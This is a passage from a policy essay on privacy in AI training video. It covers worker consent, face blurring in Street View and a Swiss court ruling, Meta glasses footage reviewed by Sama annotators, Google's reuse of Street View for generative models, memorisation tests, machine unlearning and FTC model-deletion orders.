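Collective bargaining can at least partly relieve the pressure on workers to agree, because they negotiate before any of them has to choose alone. They can ask for a higher hourly rate, retraining, or a promise that the employer won't dismiss anyone because of the recordings. In Germany, a works council, which employees elect, has a say over technical systems that can monitor staff. An employer generally can't introduce head cameras or keystroke logging until the council agrees or an arbitration panel decides.

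Workers have less influence over a system when they are consulted late. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, found that British call centres often consult worker representatives only after deciding to adopt an AI system. By then the employer has bought the equipment and will resist major changes. The petition at Meta also came after the announcement. It eventually gathered more than 1,800 signatures, but the recording stopped because of a data leak.

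Actors offer a useful precedent, since they too sell recordings that could be used to replace them. In 2023, the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA won a contract that requires film and television studios to get an actor's consent before making a digital replica and to describe how they intend to use it. The actors had bargaining power because their union was large and they had been on strike for months. Gig contributors in 108 countries would find it much harder to organise, and a supplier could replace them quickly.

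Royalties would let contributors share in a model's success, but the payments could be tiny. If NVIDIA set aside $10 million a year for the people in GR00T 2's human video, each hour of footage would earn about $25 a year. In October, Index was collecting footage at a rate of about 43 million hours a year. Spread over that much video, the same fund would pay 23 cents an hour. A share of revenue would be safer for contributors than a fixed sum because it could grow with the business. The developer would also have to keep a record of who made each clip, preferably separate from the footage.

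The right to withdraw is cheaper to provide and helps people who change their minds. Withdrawal works best before the data is used for training, so the waiting period suggested for bystanders would also suit contributors. The company should let contributors who withdraw keep the money for work already done, because having to repay a month's bonus would deter most people from withdrawing. Withdrawal does not prevent automation, for the same reason that refusal doesn't.

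The most sensible arrangement is for an employer to negotiate the terms collectively and still let each worker refuse. A union can obtain a fair price, but it shouldn't be able to agree on behalf of a worker who doesn't want to wear a head-mounted camera.

### A short test for buyers

A developer that buys footage can't learn much from a folder of signed forms, because a worker who is afraid to refuse will sign. It should pick about 20 people from the footage itself, rather than from a list the supplier has prepared, and speak to them in their own language without a supervisor present. Four questions are enough:

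1. What is the recording for, and what kind of company will get it?
2. What would have happened if you had said no?
3. How much did you receive for it, after any costs?
4. How would you get your recordings removed?

Kirubakaran could not have answered the first question. The buyer should then check the answers against the supplier's records to confirm that the bonus reached the workers and that people who refused kept their shifts. The buyer can also ask one willing contributor to withdraw a clip and see whether the supplier removes it.

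It is a warning sign if no one refuses. If each of 500 factory workers had a 1% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all 500 would agree would be less than 1%. Workers influence one another, so unanimity doesn't prove coercion, but the buyer should find out what would have happened to a worker who refused. The buyer should also be suspicious if everyone signed on the same morning, if the form is in a language the workers don't read, or if recording began before anyone signed.

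## Protecting recordings before training

Footage usually shows more than a developer needs, even when everyone paid to record it has agreed. Before training, the developer can blur identifying details, delete the originals after a fixed period and limit who may watch them. Google and European regulators argued over blurring and deletion for years. Meta's camera glasses are the most instructive case for human review.

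### How automatic blurring works

Google had too many street pictures to blur by hand. *Large-scale Privacy Protection in Google Street View* (Frome et al., 2009) describes how the company automated the work. A detector slides a small window across each picture and scores how much each patch looks like a face. A second program then checks the patches that score above a threshold and removes false alarms, using information about street scenes that the detector doesn't have. For example, a face-shaped patch four metres above the pavement probably belongs to a poster. The software blurs the remaining patches.

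With a lower threshold, the detector finds more faces but also flags more things that aren't faces. Google set the threshold low so that the detector would miss few faces, and relied on the second program to remove the false detections.

Suppose a batch of pictures contains 1,000 faces, and the detector flags 950 of them along with 20,000 patches that aren't faces. If the second program removes 95% of the false alarms and discards 3% of the real faces, the system blurs about 920 faces and 1,000 of the other patches.

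Needless blurs were a nuisance on a map. Google (2009), in a post by its privacy counsel Peter Fleischer, said that its software blurred statues, shop fronts and street names, and apparently mistook "no entry" signs for faces. Colonel Sanders, the face of KFC, was probably the image it blurred most.

A robot developer can usually tolerate more unnecessary blurring than a mapping company. If the software blurs a saucepan lid by mistake, the developer still has thousands of other clips that show one, whereas a map may have only one clear picture of a particular street sign. Hands are the exception, because the recordings are made to show them. A developer can set a low detection threshold for faces and run a separate hand detector to keep the hands from being blurred.

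### How many faces get through

In 2009, Google's automatic system adequately blurred more than 89% of faces and 94–96% of number plates in the company's test pictures. Face detection has improved a great deal since then, but the results still show how a company can blur faces on a huge scale and leave many people recognisable.

Rates for street photographs are also a poor guide to how well blurring works on first-person video. A head camera records people from the side, bent over a sink or cut off by the edge of the picture, and it moves whenever the wearer turns. Faces also appear in mirrors, on phone screens and in framed photographs. Meta built a separate system, EgoBlur, for recordings from its research glasses, and in 2023 published tests of how it performed on people of different ages, genders and skin tones. The universities behind Ego4D, a dataset of more than 3,600 hours of first-person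 video, used commercial blurring software and then had people correct its mistakes.

Small differences in the detection rate matter at this scale. The table shows how many faces in a million the software would miss, and what happens to a customer in view for ten seconds at 30 frames a second. The last column assumes that errors in each frame are independent.

| Faces detected | Missed per million faces | Clear frames of the customer, on average | Chance of at least one clear frame |
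|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100,000 | 30 of 300 | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 10,000 | 3 of 300 | 95% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 0.3 of 300 | 26% |

One clear frame can be enough to identify someone, so a rate that sounds excellent for photographs may be poor for video. In practice, mistakes cluster in consecutive frames. The software may miss a face throughout the two seconds in which the customer looks down, and find it in all the remaining frames. Clustering makes it more likely than the table indicates that a face will be blurred in every frame, but it also means that a failure can last for many frames. Developers can fix some of these failures by tracking each person through the clip and filling the gaps. If the software finds a face in frames 10 and 14, it can estimate the face's position in frames 11 to 13.

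Software with a high overall detection rate can also miss many more faces of some kinds than others. If a tenth of the faces are in profile, and the software finds 91% of those and 99.9% of the rest, its overall rate is 99%. A developer filming in kitchens, where most people are side-on to the camera, would get much worse results. The developer should therefore test the software on its own footage and measure detection rates separately for profiles, reflections and children.

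The test must also be large enough. A supplier that checks 500 faces and finds no misses has shown only that its software probably misses fewer than 0.6% (by the rule of three, as with the sample clips). To support a claim that the software catches 99.9% of faces, the supplier would need to check about 3,000 without finding a miss.

### What error the Swiss court accepted

The Swiss data protection commissioner's lawsuit over badly blurred pictures reached the country's Federal Supreme Court in 2012. A lower court had ordered Google to make everyone in Street View unrecognisable before publication, which would have meant checking pictures by hand. The blurring software's error rate was between 0.9% and 2.5%, though Google said it had since improved. The commissioner replied that even a low rate would affect many people, since Street View had about 20 million pictures of Switzerland.

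The judges agreed with him about the numbers but did not require every image to be fully anonymised. According to the Associated Press (2012), they held that "up to a maximum of 1 percent of the images uploaded" could be insufficiently anonymised, which meant up to 200,000 pictures for Switzerland. They reasoned that most of the intrusions were minor, because a typical picture showed an ordinary moment from some time ago, and that many people found the service useful.

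Google had to meet several conditions in return. The summary by datenrecht.ch, a Swiss site on data law, lists the main ones:

- Google had to keep its automatic blurring up to date with the state of the art.
- Near schools, hospitals, retirement homes, women's shelters, courts and prisons, it had to make people completely unrecognisable before publication.
- It had to correct any other picture on request, quickly and free of charge.
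- It could not publish views into enclosed gardens and courtyards from cameras higher than two metres without consent, and had up to three years to remove the existing ones.

Near the sensitive sites, Google had to hide skin colour, clothing and aids such as wheelchairs as well as faces. If this was too difficult to do person by person, it could blur the whole building and everyone around it. For corrections elsewhere, the judges wanted a clearly visible link and a Swiss postal address, and people did not have to give a reason. Google also had to advertise the option to request corrections in the media at least every three years.

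The court's 1% would be a poor general standard for developers because the court was counting pictures, whereas Frome and colleagues counted faces. If 100 street pictures contain nine faces, each in a different picture, software that misses 11% of faces will leave a clear face in only about 1% of the pictures. In video, 1% of frames amounts to 36 seconds of every hour, which is plenty of time to recognise someone.

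The Swiss court's tolerance for errors also depended on people being able to see the pictures and ask for a correction. People can't do this with unpublished training footage, so the developer has to check for errors itself. This is a reason to aim for a much lower error rate than the court accepted.

The stricter rule for sensitive sites is easier to transfer to robotics. A robot developer can discard a clip filmed outside a women's shelter and use another one, whereas a mapping company that leaves out a street has a gap in its map.

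### What a blurred face leaves

Blurring a face hides a person's identity from strangers, but often not from acquaintances. The Swiss judges noted that people may still recognise someone from the place, situation, clothes or posture. For example, colleagues can easily identify a woman who buys coffee in her nurse's uniform at 8:10 every weekday, even if her face is blurred. Someone with several clips of her can also link them by her coat or walk, and then needs only one frame that shows her face clearly to identify her in all of them.

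Software can sometimes recognise people whose faces are hidden. Oh and colleagues (2016), in *Faceless Person Recognition*, found that a handful of tagged photographs was enough to threaten people's privacy on social media even when their heads were obscured. The blur may also be too weak. In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016), McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov trained neural networks to pick the right person out of a known group from blurred or pixelated faces. A solid block of colour over the face is safer because it leaves no facial detail to analyse.

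The person wearing the camera gets even less protection, because her face is rarely in the picture. In *An Egocentric Look at Video Photographer Identity*, Hoshen and Peleg (2016) recognised wearers from a few seconds of camera movement as they walked. In *EgoPrivacy*, Li and colleagues (2025) found that general-purpose AI models, without special training, could infer attributes such as the wearer's gender and race from first-person video with 70–80% accuracy. A contributor who agreed to film her hands has probably not considered that the footage could reveal these things about her.

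A voice can identify a speaker, and what the speaker says may include their name or address. Software can disguise the voice, but this doesn't remove those details. Even if nobody appears in a recording, the view from the window, a parcel label, or the depth, time and location data can reveal which household made it.

Blurred footage will therefore often remain personal data under the GDPR, so the developer will still need a legal ground to use it. A supplier that calls its footage "anonymised" because it has blurred the faces is usually claiming too much. Blurring is still useful because it prevents a stranger from running face recognition over the archive and limits the damage if someone steals a copy.

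### Whether blurred footage trains a model as well

Evidence from image recognition suggests that developers can blur faces without making footage much less useful for training. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang and colleagues (2022) obscured the faces in a standard collection of photographs and trained recognition models on the result. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point, and what the models learned was just as useful for other tasks.

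*Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?* (Hukkelås and Lindseth, 2023) measured how anonymizing training images affects models that find people, outline them and estimate their poses. Blurring or masking reduced performance substantially, especially when it covered the whole body. Replacing real faces with realistic artificial ones caused only a small loss.

The two results are consistent because the effect of blurring depends on whether the task requires the blurred details. Most of Yang's categories were objects, so blurring faces made little difference, while Hukkelås and Lindseth were training models to analyze images of people.

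Neither experiment tested robot control, but the same reasoning suggests that blurring faces would do very little harm to a robot learning to fold laundry. A robot that hands someone a hot drink may need to see where the person is looking, and a world model trained on blurred streets may generate people with blurred faces. For these uses, artificial faces are worth the extra computation. The developer should make sure that each one looks in the same direction as the original and doesn't resemble another real person.

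A developer can run a pilot to test whether blurring faces affects performance on its own task. The pilot would compare small models trained on original and blurred copies of footage of people who have agreed to appear. If the difference is too small to measure, there is no good reason to keep faces in the rest of the footage.

### How long to keep the originals

Blurring protects people only in the blurred copy. For years after publishing Street View pictures, Google could still view clear versions. In October 2009, after European regulators had asked for a reasonable limit, it promised to blur these permanently within a year of publication, starting with any pictures that people had asked it to remove.

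Google said it kept the unblurred originals to teach its software what to blur and to correct its maps using the street names and traffic signs in the images. If the software had mistaken a "no entry" sign for a face and blurred it, for example, only the original could show that drivers shouldn't turn there.

On 11 February 2010, Alex Türk, who chaired the group of EU data protection authorities, wrote to Google that keeping Street View images for six months, rather than a year, was enough. *EU Wants Google Street View Image Retention Cut to Six Months* (Boulton, 2010) reports that the authorities had checked Street View just after it launched in new places and found very few needless blurs. Türk also expected fewer complaints as the software improved and people became familiar with the service, so Google would need less time to deal with them, according to *Google warned by EU over Street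 View map photos* (White, 2010).

Google refused. Fleischer replied that the company needed the originals for the quality of its maps and had publicly committed to a 12-month period, which it would "continue to meet globally".

The regulators had the better argument about mistakes in blurring. If the software misses a face, Google can blur it in the published copy without the original. Google needs the original only to undo a needless blur, and the regulators had found few of those. Google's argument about maps was stronger, but Google could have read the signs soon after taking the pictures and kept only the text.

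AI developers need to be especially careful about when the retention period for unblurred originals starts. Google counted from publication, so a picture published 18 months after the car took it could stay unblurred for two and a half years. Training footage is usually never published, so under a rule like Google's the period would never start, and the developer could keep the originals indefinitely. Counting from the upload avoids this.

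The longer a developer keeps unblurred originals, the more a thief or a careless employee could expose. At October's rate, Figure's Index would hold about 3.5 million hours of originals if it kept them for 30 days, 21 million for six months, and 43 million for a year. It is best to keep no originals, which is possible if the camera blurs faces before it uploads anything. If the camera lacks the computing power, 30 days should be enough to blur the footage, check a sample and correct the software.

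As with payload data, possible future use is too open-ended a reason to keep the originals, though developers will object that better software may one day extract something useful from them. Developers can instead extract what the current project needs, such as the positions of the hands, before deleting the originals. To test new versions of the blurring software, they can keep a small set of clips in which everyone has agreed to appear unblurred.

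People can still object after the developer deletes the originals. A customer who remembers being in the café at 10:15 in a red coat can find herself in a blurred clip with help from the separate log of recording times.

A deletion rule has to cover every copy, including those held by the supplier and the labelling company and those in backups, because deleting only the developer's originals achieves little. The developer can test this by asking the supplier to retrieve five clips that are past their deletion date. If the supplier can produce any of them, the rule isn't working.

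### What the annotators in Nairobi saw

In February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published interviews with annotators who had worked on recordings from Meta's Ray-Ban glasses at Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi. The Decoder reports that the annotators labelled and described objects in images and videos to train Meta's AI systems.

"We see everything - from living rooms to naked bodies," said one person who viewed the footage, according to MyJoyOnline. Viewers described people using the toilet, having sex and watching pornography, and some of the footage showed bank details. In one case, a man left his glasses recording in a bedroom, where they filmed a woman, apparently his wife, undressing.

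Meta did not deny that contractors looked at such material. It said they sometimes review content that people share with Meta AI, the glasses' assistant, to improve the product. Its UK terms state that review "may be automated or manual (human)", but few wearers are likely to have found that phrase. When the BBC asked about human review, Meta sent a link to its terms without saying which sections covered it. Annotators also told the Swedish reporters that some wearers plainly hadn't realised they were sharing the footage, according to DIGIT.

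Accounts differ on how much choice wearers had. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the footage came from users who had opted into sharing data for AI training. The Decoder points out that users can't turn off the processing the assistant needs to work. Both can be true, since sending a picture to get an answer is different from letting Meta train on it. In either case, the wearer could not consent for the woman in the bedroom.

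Meta also said it filtered the data first to protect people's privacy, for example by blurring faces. The annotators said the filter sometimes failed and they could see who was in the picture. The interviews are good evidence that intimate footage reached reviewers, especially because Meta confirmed the reviews took place. They don't show how often this happened, and Meta has not published an error rate for its filter.

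Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) called the claims "concerning" and, according to Newswav, wrote to Meta to ask how it was meeting its legal obligations. Someone later requested the correspondence under freedom of information rules. The log entry of 30 March, *IC-487988-F4L7* (2026), records that the ICO withheld the information, so outsiders can't judge Meta's answer.

Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the investigation. Meta said Sama didn't meet its standards, a claim Sama rejected, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses see*. On 16 April, after failing to save the contract, Sama announced redundancy notices affecting 1,108 employees, Kimani (2026) reports in *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees after Facebook parent Meta ends Nairobi office contract*.

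Human review continued after Meta ended the contract. In August, Gizchina's *Ray-Ban Meta Glasses Have a SERIOUS Privacy Problem You Should Know About* (2026) reported that contractors could still see some of the images that wearers sent to Meta AI. By then Meta also faced a lawsuit, which Fortune covered in September, and two US senators have since opened an inquiry, according to Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks*. Whatever Meta's reasons were for ending the contract, annotators at other companies now have a good reason to keep quiet about what they see. That is a serious loss, because they may be the only outsiders who know what is in unpublished footage.

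### Limiting what reviewers see

Labelling exposes footage to people, so a developer has to treat it as a disclosure in its own right. At Sama, the intrusion happened when a stranger watched the woman undress, even if the model learned nothing about her and nobody ever published the clip. People who worry about training footage often ask whether the finished model could reproduce someone's face, but checking for that would have come too late to prevent this intrusion.

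The most effective protection is to use software instead of human reviewers wherever software will do. A model that learns by predicting the next video frame doesn't need anyone to label objects. Platforms that pay only for accepted footage still have to check quality, but software can reject clips that are too dark or don't show any hands. Even if Index had people watch only 1% of its daily intake at normal speed, it would need about 146 reviewers working eight-hour shifts.

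When people have to review clips, a developer needs a filter that recognises nudity, bathrooms and bank cards and discards any clip containing them before a reviewer opens it. Blurring faces should not be the main defence because, although it may hide who someone is, a reviewer can still see them undressing. The filter will also make mistakes. If it catches 99% of 10,000 intimate clips, 100 still reach a reviewer.

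Paid contributors can catch some of these because they know what happened while the camera was on. The app should let them watch a recording and delete any part of it before uploading, without losing pay for the rest. This wouldn't have helped the woman in the bedroom, since the man wearing the glasses would have been the one checking. It would have helped her if the glasses had recorded only during a set task and stopped automatically when it ended.

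Developers can also show reviewers less of each clip. Someone checking how a hand grips a cup needs only a few seconds of silent video, cropped to the hand. Assigning clips to reviewers at random prevents one person from following the same household for weeks. A log of who opened each clip lets developers investigate misuse, but only if someone reads it. The same limits are needed for data used inside a company. In Meta's suspended programme for recording its employees' computers, far more people could see the data than had any reason to.

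Sama banned mobile phones and had cameras throughout the workplace. These measures make it harder for annotators to copy footage, but don't change what they have to watch. Annotators should be able to skip a disturbing clip, mark it for deletion and still be paid. They also need a way to report a failing filter directly to the developer, which should promise not to penalise them or their employer.

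A developer can test the filter by adding 100 staged clips of actors and fake bank cards to the queue and counting how many reach a reviewer. If ten get through, similar real clips are probably getting through too, and human review should stop until the developer has fixed the filter.

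## Reusing an archive, and deleting from it after training

Google designed its blurring and removal process for pictures on a map. It now also uses Street View pictures in generative AI models, including Gemini (general-purpose), Nano Banana (images) and Veo (video). If someone asks Google to blur her house today, a model may already have learned from the unblurred picture.

Reusing an old archive saves a company the expense of collecting new data, but under the GDPR, the company must justify using the data for a new purpose. It also can't remove a picture from a trained model the way it can delete a file from a folder.

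### How Street View pictures reach AI models

Google both trains and prompts its models with the pictures. In training, a developer shows a model millions of pictures and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output. In prompting, a trained model receives a picture and a request, such as to show the same street under snow, and its weights don't change. Google can immediately stop using a picture in prompts, but it can't easily undo the picture's effect on the weights.

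Google announced Maps Imagery Grounding, a prompting service, in April 2026, according to Geo Week News (2026). Google's *Maps Grounding* describes it as a private preview in which businesses can insert new subjects into a real street scene to show, for example, "a property's potential".

Project Genie uses the same technology. *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View* (Rivas, Herbert and Segaran, 2026) explains that a user picks a place in the United States, chooses a style such as "Stone Age" and describes a character. Genie then builds an interactive world that starts from the Street View picture of that place. Google also wants AI agents and robots to practise in these worlds. The Decoder's *Google pairs its Genie world model with Street View* describes a former Google product manager touring the White House this way, using indoor pictures, so the worlds aren't limited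 to what a car can photograph from the road.

### What a new blur request changes

In its imagery policy, Google promises to apply a new blur to all copies of the published picture and to keep that picture out of prompts from then on. Existing AI images stay as they are. The policy doesn't mention models that trained on the picture before the request, or promise to leave the picture out of later training. Later training would presumably use a blurred copy, since the blur covers all published copies.

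Suppose a woman hiding from a former partner asks Google in December to blur her house on Street View. Street View stops showing the house, and nobody can start a new Genie world from the unblurred picture. But a scene a stranger generated from it in June still exists, and any model trained on the picture that spring stays in use. That model is unlikely to reproduce her house, but she has no way to check.

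Google also describes its filtering differently on two pages. In its policy, it says it removes whole bodies and vehicles from pictures used for prompting. In *Discover when, where, and how we collect 360 imagery*, which lists training as well as prompting, it says it blurs pictures and removes people and vehicles "before these generative uses". Removing people before training would prevent the model from learning what a particular pedestrian looked like. If Google removes them only from prompts, the training pictures may still show someone's body, clothes and wheelchair below a blurred face.

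The policy is more specific, so it is safer to assume that the extra filtering covers only prompts. Houses remain in the training pictures on either reading. A regulator could check which reading is correct by asking for a sample of those pictures.

Bonk (2026), in *Google now uses your uploaded search media to train AI*, reports that people who upload pictures to Google's search can opt out of training in their settings. A pedestrian in a Street View picture has no such setting, and neither does a friend who appears in someone else's upload.

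### Whether pictures taken for a map may train a generator

Purpose limitation requires the new use to be compatible with the original one, unless people consent or a specific law allows it. The GDPR lists five factors for judging compatibility: the link between the purposes, the context of the collection, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for people, and the safeguards. The EDPB left this test to national regulators in its 2024 opinion on AI models, so the way it is applied here is only one reasonable reading. The test also covers pictures taken before the GDPR, because training on them today is a new use.

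Some AI uses are closely linked to mapping. Google already read street signs from the pictures to correct its maps, and using a model to help a wheelchair user find the entrance with a ramp serves much the same purpose. But one of Google's examples for Genie is a scuba dive around the Golden Gate Bridge, which has very little to do with navigation. Google would do better to assess each use separately than to ask whether "AI" is compatible with mapping.

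The context mostly counts against Google, because pedestrians had no relationship with the company and the public announcements in the years after 2007 were about a map. Google can fairly reply that the pictures have been public for years, so people already knew that strangers could see them. But that doesn't show that people expected a company to build image generators from them.

Most of the pictures show nothing sensitive, and Google has blurred most of the faces. But some show people outside clinics and places of worship. Nearly all the houses have a known address, so it is easy to connect a picture to the people who live there.

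The possible harm depends on how Google uses the picture. If a model learns from a million kerbs what a kerb looks like, no resident is worse off. Generating a scene at a real address can do much more harm, for example by showing a fire or a police raid at someone's home. Kitson (2026), in *Google disables AI tool for Google Earth after 24 hours*, reports that Google switched off a similar Google Earth tool that used satellite, aerial and 3D pictures, after users flooded it with content that reportedly broke its rules.

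Google's safeguards are good when it uses images as prompts but weak when it trains on them. In prompts, it filters out people and honours later blur requests, but it gives residents no way to opt out of training alone. A resident who knows about the training can ask Google to blur her house before the next model trains on it, but the house will then be blurred on the map too.

Google has a good case for training models that improve maps or help people and robots get around, particularly if it removes people from the pictures first. Its case for generating entertainment and advertising from recognisable homes is much weaker. Letting people refuse AI uses separately would help, and Google already has the form and the staff to handle those requests.

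Even when a new purpose is compatible, the company must tell people about it before the new use begins. It can't write to everyone who ever walked past a mapping car. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for consultation, a company may not have to inform people individually if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The draft covers data scraped from the internet, so it would apply to a rival that copied Street View pictures rather than to Google's own archive. But both companies would have the same difficulty contacting people individually, and public notices are the obvious solution for both.

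In Germany, Google agreed in 2010 to obscure objectors' buildings in its raw footage, so it has no clear pictures of those buildings from that time to reuse. Those opt-out requests didn't carry over to the new pictures in 2023. If a household didn't opt out again, the archive may now include a clear picture of its building, and Google's policy doesn't list any countries whose pictures it excludes from training.

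### What Apple, Niantic and Ring told people

Apple photographs streets for Look Around, its equivalent of Street View. On its image collection page, Apple says it also uses blurred pictures from surveys since March 2025 to train models that recognise, create and enhance images. Apple added this statement that month, after leaving the page unchanged for a long time, according to 9to5Mac (2025).

Apple's reuse is easier to defend than Google's because Apple excludes pictures taken before its starting date from this wider training. People can in principle also read about the training before a car arrives, but Apple's schedule is even vaguer than Google's old German list, with vehicle surveys in every US state except Alaska for the whole of 2026. Apple accepts requests to blur a face, number plate or house, but it doesn't explain in its notice what happens to models that have already trained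 on the picture.

From 2020, Niantic, the creator of Pokémon Go, offered players in-game rewards for filming a landmark from several sides. The scans helped it place virtual objects accurately in the real world. In November 2024, the company announced that it was using such scans to build a "large geospatial model", which would let machines recognise a place and infer the parts nobody had filmed. It later stressed that scanning was optional and that merely playing the game didn't train the model.

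This reuse is closer to the original purpose than an underwater bridge is to a street map, and the players chose to film. But a player who scanned a statue for a few virtual items in 2021 probably didn't expect to help robots navigate. In 2025, Niantic sold its games to Scopely and moved its mapping business into a new company, Niantic Spatial. Different companies now hold the players' accounts and the model built from their scans, which makes it harder for a player to know whom to ask for deletion.

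Customers of Ring, Amazon's home camera company, bought its cameras for security, but before March 2018 staff and contractors also watched and labelled some of the recordings for research and development. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, charged Ring with deceptive and unfair practices. Ring settled in 2023 without admitting the allegations. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023), accepting broad terms of use doesn't count as consent. A developer that plans to train on home recordings should therefore ask customers for separate consent to that use.

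### What a developer can delete from a dataset

A developer can delete a clip from its training dataset if it can find the clip. It also has to delete whatever it made from the clip, such as labels, finger positions, face measurements and shortened copies. These files are easy to miss because they often sit in different systems under different names. Each one should keep the random clip number of the original, so that a single search finds them all.

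Copies outside the company are harder to recall. A contract can oblige a supplier to delete its copy, but NVIDIA has no practical way to retrieve a clip from everyone who has downloaded the human video it released. Contributors should know before they film whether a developer intends to publish their footage, because withdrawing it later will achieve much less once it has been published.

Deletion from the dataset protects people from future training runs. It doesn't change models that have already trained on the clip.

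### Why a model is harder

During training, every clip slightly changes a huge number of a model's weights, and later clips change the same weights again. The model therefore has no separate entry for each recording, and an engineer can't find and reverse the changes that came from one customer's visit to a café.

Most clips leave nothing in a trained model that anyone could recover, but a model can memorise part of its training data and reproduce it almost exactly. In 2023, researchers tested the image generator Stable Diffusion on 350,000 of the pictures that appeared most often in its training data. They generated 500 images for each and found near copies of about 100 of the originals. That is roughly 0.03% of the pictures most at risk, so the risk to an ordinary picture was very low. But the copies included photographs of real people, and a low average rate does not help someone whose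 face is reproduced.

Repetition is a particular concern for sensor data. A mapping car photographs the same house from several points along the road and returns years later, and a video shows the same room in many consecutive frames. Developers can reduce the risk with little effort by removing near-duplicates before training, although a robot may need some consecutive frames to learn how things move.

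Courts and researchers also disagree about what memorisation is. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files Are in the Computer*, find that opposing sides in copyright lawsuits often talk past one another. They say a model has memorised a work if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model. On this view, the copy is in the model whether or not anyone extracts it. In November 2025, a Munich court took a similar view of song lyrics in OpenAI's models, a week after a London court held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy of the pictures it trained on. Both were copyright cases, but regulators face the same question when someone asks them to treat a model as personal data.

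### What memorisation tests can find

The simplest test is to try to make the model reproduce its training data. For a world model, the tester could supply the first second of a training clip from someone's kitchen and compare what the model generates next with the rest of the clip. If the model correctly generates a photograph on the wall that wasn't visible in the first second, that would be strong evidence of memorisation.

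Another test, called membership inference, is meant to determine whether a particular clip was in the training data. Models often predict clips they were trained on slightly better than similar clips they weren't. The difference is usually small in large models trained on each clip only once, so the test produces many errors. It would be poor evidence for a bystander who wanted to prove that a company had used her picture.

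The EDPB points out that when an attack on a model fails, this shows only that the model resists that attack. A developer can make its tests more informative by planting invented details in the training data, for example with a staged clip of a room where a parcel shows a fake address. It can include some of these clips once and others 10 or 100 times, then measure how many repetitions it takes before an attack recovers the address. Because the developer invented the details, it knows what to look for and doesn't put a real person at risk.

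### What unlearning can remove

Machine unlearning means trying to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain data. The only fully reliable method is to delete the data and retrain from scratch. JD Supra's *Machine Unlearning* calls retraining the cleanest option but prohibitively expensive for large language models. If a training run takes two months, retraining for 200 deletion requests one at a time would take more than 33 years, so a developer would have to collect requests and retrain for all of them together.

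Splitting the training data can reduce the work. If a developer divides its footage into 100 equal parts and trains a separate small model on each, it has to retrain only one model after a deletion. The saving shrinks as requests accumulate, because 100 requests spread at random would affect about 63 of the parts. The combined system also tends to perform worse, since each small model is trained on only 1% of the footage. This may be acceptable for recognising a few household objects, but not for a general robot controller that depends on varied footage.

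Approximate methods adjust the finished model instead. For example, the developer can train it briefly to get the unwanted clips wrong while keeping its performance on everything else. This takes far less computing, but it may only hide the information rather than remove it. In experiments published in 2024, language models retained about 21% of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. The figure rose to 83% when the researchers stored the weights at lower precision, a common way to reduce the computing needed to run a model. A little further training can also bring back information that seemed to be gone.

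The developer can also leave the model unchanged and block certain outputs. Blocking is fast and often works well, but to stop a generator from showing someone's house, the filter needs a description or picture of the house to compare outputs with. The developer therefore has to keep data about the person who asked for deletion. And if the developer has released the model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter.

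How good these methods need to be depends on what the person objects to. The woman hiding from her former partner wants her house to stop appearing, and a reliable filter does that. A seamstress who doesn't want a company to profit from her skill gains nothing from a filter, because the robot still works as well as before. Only retraining without the footage would address her objection.

Tech Policy Press concludes that this makes true erasure infeasible for large models. That is right for a model already in use, but too pessimistic over a longer period, because developers often replace their models. If they train the next model from scratch, deletions from the dataset take effect in it. Deletions don't take effect if developers start from the old model's weights, and may only partly take effect if they train the new model on the old one's output.

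### When a model counts as anonymous

If a model contains no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models don't store personal data. The EDPB rejected that as a general rule in December. It considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that anyone could extract someone's data from it or obtain that data through queries, even by accident. It says regulators should consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

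A robot controller that outputs only motor commands should pass this test more easily than a world model, because arm movements rarely reveal whose kitchen the training data came from. A model like GR00T 2 also predicts what the camera will see next, so it could in principle generate images of part of a real home. The Board expects regulators to consider different levels of testing for a model that only employees can use and one that is available to the public.

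The developer has to document its case, including how it selected and filtered the data, which attacks it tried and the results. If a regulator can't confirm from the documentation that the measures worked, it may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to show compliance.

When a developer has trained a model on data unlawfully, a regulator can order it to erase part of the dataset, all of it, or the model itself, if that is proportionate. But if the model is truly anonymous, the Board says, the unlawful training shouldn't affect its later use. This makes sense for data protection, since the model has no personal data left to protect. It also means that a developer might break the law, strip out the personal data and keep most of the benefit. The rule is therefore tolerable only if regulators act against the original collection, which they can still do.

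### What the FTC ordered companies to destroy

A model deletion order requires a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and the models built from them. The FTC began using these orders in 2019. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, reasoned that a company that collects data illegally shouldn't profit from the data or from any algorithm developed with them (quoted in Mintz, 2024).

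| Company | Data at issue | What it had to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Facebook users' data, obtained by deception | The data, and any algorithms or equations that came from them |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Photos and videos in a storage app | Files from deactivated accounts, face measurements made without consent, and models built with users' biometric data |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers), 2022 | Children's data from its Kurbo app | All work product that resulted from collecting the data |
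| Ring, 2023 | Home recordings that staff had labelled before March 2018 | The recordings, face measurements, and models built from the labelling |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Pictures of shoppers from face recognition in its stores | The pictures, and models derived from them |

The FTC's deletion orders have been broadly worded from the start. Locke Lord (2024) quotes the Cambridge Analytica order as covering work product that originated "in whole or in part" from the data. That company had already gone bankrupt, so Everalbum was the first real test. JOLT Digest explains that Everalbum had used photos from its consumer app, Ever, to develop face recognition that it sold to businesses under another name. Student Privacy Compass' *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* describes how the order against WW extended the remedy to children's data, which home video almost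 certainly contains.

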